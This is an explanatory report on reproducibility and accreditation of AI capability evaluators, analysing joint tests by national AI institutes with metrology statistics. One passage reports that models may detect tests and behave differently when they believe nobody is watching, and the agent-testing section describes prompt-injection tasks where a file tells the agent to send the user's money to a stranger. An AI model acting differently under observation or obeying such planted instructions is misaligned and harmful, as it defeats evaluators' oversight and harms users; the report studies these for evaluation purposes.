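# Reproducibility across AI testing bodies and the accreditation of AI capability evaluators

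## Who tests AI models and what accreditation means

AI capability evaluators test what an AI model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide somebody through a dangerous biological procedure. They include government institutes, independent organisations and the companies that build the models. In accreditation, an authorised body examines a laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent to perform specified tests. The practice is much older than AI evaluation and is familiar from laboratories that test drinking water, fuel and building materials. AI evaluators have so far worked largely outside this system.

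The case for accrediting AI evaluators is that equally competent testers can get different results for the same model. Suppose a law requires developers to restrict access to any model that can complete at least half of a set of realistic hacking tasks. If one tester reports 46% and another reports 55%, the developer must restrict access only under the second result, and the regulator has no obvious way to choose between them. New US laws on evaluators are making such disputes more likely.

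Neither tester necessarily made a mistake. They may have used different harnesses (the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, limits and scoring code). One may have put more work into elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. They may have tested different checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. Chance may also explain some of the gap, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the test has 100 tasks and the model has a 50% chance of solving each, chance alone gives each score a standard error of 5 percentage points and the difference between the two scores a standard error of about 7, so a 9-point gap would not be unusual.

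### The three kinds of tester

Governments have only recently begun testing AI models. The UK set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, after the first global summit on AI safety, and the institute tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). It is the best-funded government agency that does this regularly, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026). Even with that funding, its access to models is not guaranteed. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute before release, and it dropped the request only in October. When Bloomberg pressed the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on how long the new arrangement would last,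 he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its earlier reports use the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed in 2026, and NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and in 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the institute test their models before and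 after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The US center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST has issued guidance under the CAISI name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The halt seems to concern reports on how particular models performed, which anyone comparing institutes would need.

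Smaller institutes have picked narrower questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, has written about how to test a complete AI system in realistic conditions, whereas most evaluators test only the model.

Outside evaluators are non-governmental organisations that test models they did not build, whether or not the developer pays them. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are a few dozen in the world. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for testing how well models carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio tests biological capabilities, and Redwood Research focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

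These organisations often have little time for testing. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its public release, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A low score after four days may therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the tester didn't have time to find it.

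The third group is developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which test their own models in-house and have fuller access to them than anyone else. They look for skill in areas such as hacking and biology, and for bad behaviour such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. A developer that finds a dangerous skill may train the model to refuse certain requests, and one that finds bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release. Developers usually publish results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR found that these reports can give little detail on how the developer reached its figures. Another laboratory would struggle to repeat a test without knowing its settings.

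The three groups also test for different reasons, which is itself a source of disagreement. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard and a ministry deciding whether to warn hospitals could both follow that advice and end up with different tests of the same capability.

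Government institutes have a forum for working on some of these problems. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US met in San Francisco, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and set out its purpose in a mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the UK government announced that the group had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, 2025). The members stayed the same and the UK became coordinator. The new name drops "safety", and the group now describes its work as the science of measurement.

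The Network's first results under that name appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). It records agreement that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to replicate the results, and should include estimates of uncertainty. Members could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be, and they left open how much an evaluator should publish when the details of a test could help somebody misuse a model. Later in 2026 the Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules make two evaluations comparable, elicitation, and logging. It is advisory, and the Network does not inspect evaluators to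 see whether they follow it.

### Agreement and correctness

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate words for the different ways a result can be good. Diesel fuel testing can illustrate them. American rules cap sulfur in highway diesel at 15 parts per million. In a worked example on the website of the Steel Founders' Society of America (SFSA), a laboratory measures the sulfur in diesel twice and gets 17 and then 14, one above the cap and one below it.

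*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the same test under the same conditions. The international vocabulary of metrology, kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, lists what has to stay fixed (JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*): the procedure, the operators, the measuring system, the operating conditions and the location, with all measurements made within a short time. The test method for sulfur has a published repeatability limit for the difference between two results, r = 0.23 × √X, where X is their average. For results of 14 and 17, X is 15.5 and r is 0.91. The results differ by 3, so the ordinary scatter of the method is not a believable explanation, and the laboratory should look for a fault.

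*Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when different laboratories test the same item by the same method. The limit is wider, R = 0.5 × √X, because instruments and staff also differ. Near the legal cap, at X = 15, R is about 1.9. Two laboratories could therefore report 14.1 and 15.9 for the same fuel and both have done acceptable work, even though the fuel is legal by the first result and illegal by the second. A regulator who knows R can plan for this by averaging results from several laboratories or allowing a margin around the cap. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent pair of limits for AI capability tests.

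JCGM allows the measuring systems in a reproducibility comparison to use different procedures, which is looser than requiring "the same method". The distinction matters a great deal for AI models, where the same item means the same checkpoint, and the same method means the same harness, limits and scoring. If two evaluators each use their own harness, the gap between their scores mixes differences between laboratories with differences between methods, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which is larger. The Network's consensus text adds to the confusion by asking that evaluations be "repeatable" so that others can replicate them, where a metrologist would say "reproducible".

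Close agreement between laboratories does not prove that their results are correct. For example, ten laboratories might calibrate their instruments with reference fuel from one supplier whose label gives the wrong sulfur content, so that all ten read 3 parts per million too low. Their repeatability and reproducibility would be excellent, but they would all approve fuel containing 17 parts per million as if it contained 14. In Technical Note 1297, NIST reserves the word "accuracy" for closeness to the value of the measurand, the quantity to be measured, and warns against using "precision" in its place.

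*Validity* is whether a result supports the conclusion that somebody draws from it. The sulfur figure may be exactly right and still be a poor basis for calling the fuel clean if there is water in the tank. AI tests are very vulnerable to this problem. Suppose five evaluators give a model the same multiple-choice virology exam and all record 80%. If the law concerns whether the model could help a novice produce a virus in a real laboratory, the matching scores don't answer that question. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test.

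Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when the models believe nobody is watching. If a model detects a test and changes its behaviour, it may do so for every tester. The laboratories would then get the same results, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

### The chain of trust

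A regulator or judge can rarely rerun a laboratory's tests. As a substitute, accreditation provides a chain of separate bodies, each with a limited job.

Accreditation begins with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish ISO/IEC 17025, the general requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. Their committees write the requirements but do not inspect laboratories.

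An accreditation body then checks individual laboratories against the standard. Cofrac does this in France and the International Accreditation Service (IAS) does it in the United States. According to IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), someone with authority to bind the laboratory signs an application committing it to fulfil the criteria. Assessors examine the laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records, and return at intervals. Accreditation covers only the tests and methods for which the laboratory has shown competence, which are listed in its scope of accreditation. An AI evaluator accredited for a set of hacking tasks would not thereby be accredited in biology. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

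The laboratory performs the test and issues a report. For an AI model, a useful report would identify the checkpoint, describe the harness, and give the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score.

The regulator or court comes last and decides how much weight to give the report. Officials and judges can discount an accredited result unless a statute requires them to accept it. A judge might accept that the evaluator is competent but still find that its test has little to do with the wording of the law, or that the developer has changed the model since the test.

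Accreditation is only as good as the test method it covers, and ISO/IEC 17025 does not supply one. A fuel laboratory can use an established sulfur method that comes with precision figures. AI evaluators mostly devise their own tests, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An accreditation body would have to judge these methods in a field where the basics are still disputed. It would also have to find assessors who understand the tests, probably from the same few dozen organisations that it assesses.

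### Accreditation, certification, licensing and registration

Accreditation is recognition that a laboratory can perform particular tests properly, whereas certification is a statement that a product, person or management system meets stated requirements. People often use the two words interchangeably. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* lists ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and separate standards for the bodies that certify products (17065), management systems (17021-1) and persons (17024). An accreditation body accredits the certifier, which then certifies the company. Even a well-earned certificate for how a developer manages AI risks is not evidence that the developer's hacking test gives the right answer.

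A licence is revocable permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. American legislators use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an outside evaluator that a public authority has designated or licensed. The authority could make accreditation a condition of the licence, or it could set different conditions, such as insurance or freedom from financial ties to developers.

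Registration has the weakest requirements. An organisation enters its name on an official list so that the authority knows who is active and where to find them. The authority may check only that the form is complete. Confusingly, American companies call themselves "ISO registered" when they mean that a certifier has certified their management system. An evaluator could be both licensed and publicly registered without any outside expert ever having examined its tests.

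## Three government institutes test one model: measuring how far they disagree

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same AI model on the same public questions and compared their scores. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, lists the exercise as the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024), which the institutes prepared for its founding meeting, gives the scores and the reasons for the gaps between them. Later exercises tested AI agents, as UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes. The first exercise is easier to analyse because each institute gave one score per test.

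The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so they did not need special access from Meta. Their experts met weekly, recorded the settings they chose and used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. They wanted to learn how to test together, and none of the questions concerned a dangerous skill. They chose benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with recorded answers) that they knew were probably "saturated", meaning that leading models already score near the top. All three institutes ran GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. Only the US institute ran MMMLU, a test in 14 languages, so there is no other score to compare with its result.

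### An arithmetic gap that came from software

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 1,319 problems in the test set. Each problem takes between two and eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many cans are left? The model writes out an answer, software picks out the final number, and the model gets the point if that number exactly matches the recorded answer.

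The three institutes set up the test in broadly the same way. Each showed the model eight worked examples before every problem ("eight-shot prompting") and had it write out its reasoning before answering ("chain of thought"). The model scored 96.4% ± 0.5 in the US institute's test, 94.8% ± 0.6 in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's, with no error stated. The US and Singapore scores were the furthest apart, by 6.5 points, even though those two institutes used the same eight examples. The model got about one problem in ten wrong in Singapore's test, nearly three times as many as in the US test.

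The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that differences in token limits and output parsing had caused the gap. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or less, that a language model writes one at a time, and a token limit caps their number. If the limit cuts the model off halfway through its reasoning, there is no final answer to mark, or the software may take a number from the unfinished working instead. Parsing is how the software finds the answer in the output. A parser that searches for a number after a fixed phrase will miss a correct answer phrased another way. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The institutes did not publish their token limits or how much each cause contributed to the gap.

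Parsing can distort scores far more than this. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) gives GSM8K scores for a much smaller Llama model under two scoring rules labelled FE and SM, which presumably stand for flexible extraction and strict match. One compressed version scored 77.4% under FE and 14.5% under SM. A less compressed version scored 79.1% and 37.7%. The extra compression therefore appears to lower the model's score by about 2 points under FE and 23 under SM.

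This kind of compression, called quantization, stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. The institutes list it among the choices that can change a score. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) measured its effect on Llama 3.1 and found that 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original's accuracy on average, and 97.8% on the task with the largest loss. On a score of 96.4, those losses would be about 0.2 and 2.1 points. Quantization to 8 bits is therefore unlikely to have caused Singapore's gap by itself, though it might explain some of the smaller gap between the US and the UK.

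Singapore would have struggled to find the problem alone, because a score of 89.9% is believable for this model and rerunning the same code would have given roughly the same figure.

However, the institutes already knew the scores when they looked for bugs, and they had no obvious reason to keep looking once the scores agreed. A bug that lowered all three scores equally would have gone unnoticed. The exercise also had no assigned value, which a proficiency test uses to reveal such bugs.

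Statistical tests for outliers are little help with so few laboratories. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the current standard for experiments on precision, includes Grubbs' test, which measures how many standard deviations the most extreme result lies from the mean. With three results, that number cannot exceed 1.155, and the usual cut-off for an outlier is almost the same. Singapore's first score was 1.12 standard deviations from the mean, so it would have passed. The institutes discussed pre-registration, in which testers commit to their methods before they see any results.

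### A reading gap that came from prompts

SQuAD 2.0 (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset) tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and decline to answer when the passage does not contain the answer. For this version, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018) paid crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whales and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. It does not name the treaty, but a careless reader asked for the name will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The institutes used the test to measure how often the model "hallucinates", or gives a plausible but false answer.

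The score is called F1. For an answerable question, precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the recorded answer, and recall (R) is the share of the recorded answer's words that the model gave. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If the recorded answer is a single word and the model gives it inside a ten-word sentence, precision is 0.1, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.18. For an unanswerable question, the model gets 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other response. The final score is the average over all questions, usually written out of 100. In the development set, 5,945 of the 11,873 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score 50, compared with the human score of 89.

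The model scored 82.7 ± 0.3 at the US institute, 77.5 at Singapore's and 73.3 ± 0.4 at the UK's. The institutes had used different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, while Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples. The US gave no examples, but it had the model reason before answering, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt for this test. The US score was 9.4 points above the UK's, about a quarter of the gap between the score for always abstaining and human performance.

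The scoring rule makes scores very sensitive to the prompt. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible can raise F1 even if the model understands the passage no better. Instructions about when to abstain also matter, particularly because many of the questions are poor. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) rejected 86 of 250 sampled SQuAD 2.0 questions as badly written. One was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had written by changing "is" to "isn't" in an ordinary question. Whether a model answers that or abstains may depend more on its instructions than on how well it reads.

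These are only possible explanations, because the institutes did not publish the prompts themselves. No one can tell from the three scores how much the reasoning step contributed, because the US institute also changed the instructions. To separate the two effects, one institute would have to test both sets of instructions, each with and without the reasoning step.

### From three scores to a reproducibility limit

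The ISO 5725 series of standards sets out how to estimate a reproducibility limit like the one for sulfur in diesel, and the pilot's scores allow a rough attempt for AI tests. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, write the basic model as

Y = μ + L + E

where Y is one result, μ is the general mean, L is the amount by which a particular laboratory tends to read high or low, and E is random error that changes from run to run. For an AI evaluator, L would include the lasting effects of its harness and settings. Since L and E are independent, their variances add:

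σ_R² = σ_r² + σ_L²

In words, the reproducibility variance is the repeatability variance plus the between-laboratory variance.

The difference between single results from two laboratories has a variance of 2σ_R², so its standard deviation is √2 × σ_R. If the results follow a normal distribution, 95% of such differences are smaller than the reproducibility limit of 1.96 × √2 × σ_R, or about 2.8σ_R. BSI's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, another part of the same series, covers how to calculate such limits and use them to check results.

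The standard experiment has each laboratory measure the same sample several times, which makes it possible to estimate σ_r² and σ_L² separately. The institutes published one score each. The variance of three single scores estimates σ_R² as a whole, without showing how it divides. For GSM8K after debugging, the mean is 95.8 and the scores differ from it by 0.6, −1.0 and 0.4. The squares of these differences add up to 1.52, and dividing by 2 (one fewer than the number of laboratories) gives a variance of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The same calculation for the other scores gives these results:

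| | GSM8K, first scores | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Reproducibility limit | 9.5 | 2.4 | 13.2 |
| 95% interval for the standard deviation | 1.8 to 21 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 2.5 to 30 |

The institutes' stated errors allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance came from within each laboratory and how much from differences between them. On GSM8K, errors of 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to a variance of about 0.3, out of a total of 11.5 before debugging, so nearly all of it came from differences between laboratories. On SQuAD 2.0, the stated errors account for only about 0.1 out of 22.2. Repeating the same tests more times would hardly have brought those scores closer together.

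The 4.7 points for SQuAD measure the spread from laboratories and prompts combined. This is not strictly a reproducibility standard deviation, because ISO 5725 requires a single method, as *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) explains, and the institutes chose different prompts on purpose. There is some precedent for doing the calculation anyway. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018) applied the ISO formulas to laboratories that had used different techniques on porous materials, on the grounds that the results would still indicate how consistent the laboratories were. Another three institutes with other prompts could easily get a much larger or smaller spread on SQuAD.

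Even for GSM8K, three laboratories are too few to estimate the spread of scores precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. After debugging, the institutes' true standard deviation could be anywhere from half a point to more than five points. The intervals before and after debugging also overlap, so the scores alone would not prove that debugging improved agreement. The good evidence that it did comes from the logs, where the institutes could see what had gone wrong.

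Narrowing the interval would take many more participants. With all ten founding members of the Network, it would have run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with 30 laboratories, from 0.8 to 1.3 times. More elaborate statistics can't replace additional laboratories. Takeshita and colleagues simulated experiments of various sizes to test methods that repeatedly resample the data, and found that some of the corrections made the estimates worse when there were only three laboratories with three results each.

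Checking the pilot's scores against the limits in the table would also be uninformative, because the limits were calculated from those same scores. The largest gap among three results can never be more than twice their standard deviation, so the scores will always pass a limit of 2.8 standard deviations. Testing the limits would require new results from other laboratories. The 2.4-point limit for GSM8K would also be a bad guide to a harder test, because scores so close to 100 have little room to differ.

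### The remaining gap between the US and the UK

After the debugging, the American and British scores on GSM8K were still 1.6 points apart. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on the meaning of "±", which the institutes did not define. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). With GSM8K's 1,319 questions, this is 0.51 points for a score of 96.4% and 0.61 points for 94.8%. The institutes reported 0.5 and 0.6, so "±" is almost certainly one standard error. A 95% interval would have been about ± 1.0 and ± 1.2.

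If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.78 points. The 1.6-point gap is about 2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, so the difference is barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

But the errors are correlated, because both institutes used the same questions. The standard error measures how much a score would vary across different sets of 1,319 problems. An unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the gap between them about the same.

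Faulty questions, such as the one about Tina's party, have a similar effect. The six guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 cans, which leaves 14. Cobbe and colleagues' printed solution includes a stray 3, which brings the total to 25 and the answer to 11. If that problem were in the test set, every institute would mark a model wrong for correctly answering 14. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues rejected 26 of 300 sampled problems as badly written, although elsewhere in the same paper they put the error rate at 5%.

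The size of the gap in standard errors depends on how many problems the model failed in both tests. It got about 48 problems wrong in the American test and 69 in the British one, a difference of 21. If the model failed no problem in both tests, the institutes disagreed on 48 + 69 = 117 problems, and the standard error of the difference is about √117, or 10.8 problems. The gap is then 1.9 standard errors, close to the figure that assumes independence. If 24 of the American failures were also British failures, the institutes disagreed on only 69 problems and the gap is 2.5 standard errors. If all 48 were, they disagreed on 21 problems, all in the same direction, and the gap is 4.6 standard errors. The model probably fails many of the same problems wherever it runs, so the ratio of 2 likely understates the disagreement.

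Miller recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison for two models given the same test, and it works equally well for two institutes testing the same model. The institutes shared their logs with each other, so they could do the calculation exactly. Nobody else can do it from the published scores.

The stated errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% below their proper size. If that were true of the pilot, the ratio of 2 would fall to between 0.8 and 1.2, and chance could explain the gap. GSM8K is a simpler case than most, though, because software marks the answers against recorded numbers. On balance the gap is probably real, and the UK's choice of worked examples, quantization or an undiscovered bug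 could each account for about a point.

The US–UK gap on SQuAD is too large to be explained by sampling error. It is 9.4 points, about 19 times its standard error if the errors in the two scores are independent. The standard errors are probably too small, because SQuAD asks many questions about each passage and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. On DROP, a similar reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. A similar increase for SQuAD would still leave the gap at about 6 standard errors.

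### An invented legal line at 80

If a law imposed extra duties on any model that scored at least 80 on SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 405B would meet the threshold in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones. No such law exists, and a reading test would be an odd basis for one.

The American score is 9 standard errors above the line and the British score is about 17 below it, so an expert from either institute could honestly testify that chance could not explain their result. A court could not detect the disagreement from the stated errors, because they cover chance variation in which questions are in the test but not the choice of prompt, which accounts for most of the difference.

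ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1986) notes in its introduction that unavoidable random error may explain a difference between a test result and a specified value. A margin around the line, like the one a regulator might allow around the sulfur cap, would have to be wide. With a standard deviation of 4.7 points, a single score would need to be about 9 points from the line, below 71 or above 89, to show which side the model is on. All three institutes' scores and the human score of 89 are within that margin.

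The margin would also not change developers' incentives. A developer that wanted to stay below 80 could look for an evaluator that used basic instructions and no examples, and the evaluator would not have to do anything dishonest.

### Mistakes and choices of method

Singapore replaced its GSM8K score once it understood why the score differed. No institute withdrew its SQuAD score, because each had run the test it meant to run. A practical way to tell a mistake from a legitimate choice of method is to show the laboratory why its result differs and see whether it wants to correct it. The distinction isn't always this clear. A short token limit is a mistake if it cuts off answers by accident, but an evaluator might choose one deliberately to find out what a model can do with few tokens.

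A common protocol can remove disagreement caused by differences in method. If the institutes had agreed on the SQuAD prompt, the number of examples and whether the model should reason first, most of the 9-point gap would probably have disappeared. But they would still have had to choose a prompt, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the test. Basic instructions may be close to what an ordinary user would write. For a law about what a model is capable of, the American score is more relevant, because a high score under one prompt shows that the model can perform at that level, even if it scores lower under another.

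The US approach of adjusting a prompt until the score improves can end up fitting the prompt to the particular questions in the test. Rajpurkar and colleagues avoided a similar problem by adjusting their models on the development set and reporting scores on separate test questions. The institutes did not say whether the US kept any questions back. The stated errors of 0.3 and 0.4 are about what the 11,873 development questions would give, which suggests that the US and UK used that set for their scores. If the US also adjusted its prompt on those questions, its score of 82.7 is probably somewhat too high.

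The institutes also considered reporting a range of scores across different prompts. A regulator would learn more from the range than from a score on one agreed prompt, because it would show that this model's result depends heavily on how the tester asks. Producing a range would cost more, and a law with a single threshold would still need a rule for turning it into a yes or a no.

A protocol is much less reliable at preventing mistakes. The US and Singapore had agreed on eight-shot prompting, chain of thought and the examples themselves, yet they still had the largest gap on GSM8K. A more detailed protocol that fixed the token limit and the parsing rule might have prevented this error, but a laboratory can believe it is following a protocol when its code does something else. Requiring everyone to use the same code would stop them from making different mistakes, but a bug in that code would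 affect every score, much as the mislabelled reference fuel affected all ten fuel laboratories.

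## Joint government tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, an email account or a web browser. Agent results are harder to compare than those from the question-answering tests in the 2024 pilot. An arithmetic problem has one recorded answer, which software can check. An agent may run dozens of commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it away from real systems, and a missing file or a blocked connection can make it fail at any point. A small early difference, such as opening a different file at the third step, may also leave two laboratories with very different runs of the same task. To assess whether the agent behaved safely, a person or a second model also has to judge the whole sequence of actions.

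The International Network's second joint exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. It did not yet involve agents, as the models only had to hold conversations. Pass rates reached about 99% in some categories.

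The same nine members moved on to testing agents in the third exercise. They released the results on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The US institute was not a participant in either exercise, although the third used its code for some of the hacking tasks.

### One laboratory and many graders

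Singapore led the part of the third exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for carrying them out. UK AISI puts the totals at about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap. For example, a file the agent had to read might contain an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the task and ignored the instruction. On average across languages, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%.

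This part of the exercise hardly compares laboratories. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, once for each model and language, while the other institutes translated tasks and graded the output. Korea and France ran their own tests to study the effects of changing the temperature, model and grading prompt, not to check Singapore's scores. Comparing scores across languages does not isolate differences between laboratories either. Kenya's annotators graded the Kiswahili runs and Japan's graded the Japanese ones, so a low score in one language could come from the model, the translation or a strict annotator.

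In the exercise, human annotators and two judge models (language models that grade another model's output) assessed the same transcripts. The judges' grades differed from the humans' in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, but a judge might pass it because the agent never finished. For one transcript, a judge's output recorded that the agent had started the task but classed the result as an outright refusal.

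An overall pass rate can hide this kind of disagreement completely. In the full report, which UK AISI wrote with the other participants, Japan's institute compares its own annotators' grades with a judge model's for the same English runs. Its percentages for the better-scoring model convert into these numbers of passes:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passes, human graders | Passes, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
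| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request with a privacy risk | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The human graders and the judge both arrived at a pass rate of 56%, but they disagreed on at least 30 of the 156 tasks. The judge was more lenient than the humans on malicious requests and stricter on hidden instructions. These differences cancelled out in the totals, so a regulator who saw only the totals would have missed the disagreement.

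Human graders also differed from one another. On the 25 harmless English tasks, the weaker model passed seven (28%) in Japan's results and three (12%) in Australia's, although the transcripts should have been the same. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. When a run had a technical failure, some annotators forced a pass or a fail, while others readily marked it "not applicable".

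The treatment of those unassessable runs also affects the figures for judge models. The main results exclude them, and the highest disagreement rate for any language is 41%. In Australia's results for Mandarin Chinese, one judge disagreed with humans on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leakage tasks. Australia attributes part of the difference between those two rates to runs marked "not applicable". Two institutes could therefore report quite different error rates for the same judge even if they agreed on every transcript that both considered gradable.

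### Three institutes with the same settings

The cybersecurity part of the exercise was much closer to an interlaboratory comparison. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and Intercode. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges and Intercode has 79 mostly easier ones. In each challenge, the agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag, so software can mark the result without a judge. The three institutes first ran a shared baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and access to Bash and Python. Each institute then changed different settings.

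The institutes did not publish how closely their three baselines agreed. Their report breaks the scores down by model, benchmark and setting, but not by institute. The omission is frustrating, because a regulator would most want to compare the results of three laboratories running the same agents on the same tasks.

The closest published figures come from a version of the baseline at temperature 1.0, which the institutes used when they compared prompts. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5% of attempts on Intercode and 8.2% on Cybench.

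With some prompts, the Intercode score's standard deviation between passes through the tasks was 4.5 points for Model E and 5.5 for Model F. If it is about 5 points for a single pass, it is 5/√10, or 1.6 points, for the average of ten. Ten-pass baselines from two laboratories that differed only by chance would then be within 1.96 × √2 × 1.6, or about 4.4 points, of each other 95% of the time. A larger gap would have suggested a difference in set-up, such as the parsing fault in the pilot.

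Without separate baselines, a fault in one laboratory could also look like the effect of a setting. If one institute ran all the high-temperature tests on unreliable virtual machines, scores would fall as the temperature rose, and anyone who saw only the combined results would attribute the drop to temperature.

### Temperature, attempts and token limits

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's success rate changed little. In their closing list of findings, the institutes attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI repeats this on its website. But several analyses in the full report show the decline in Model E, so the labels in the summary are probably swapped.

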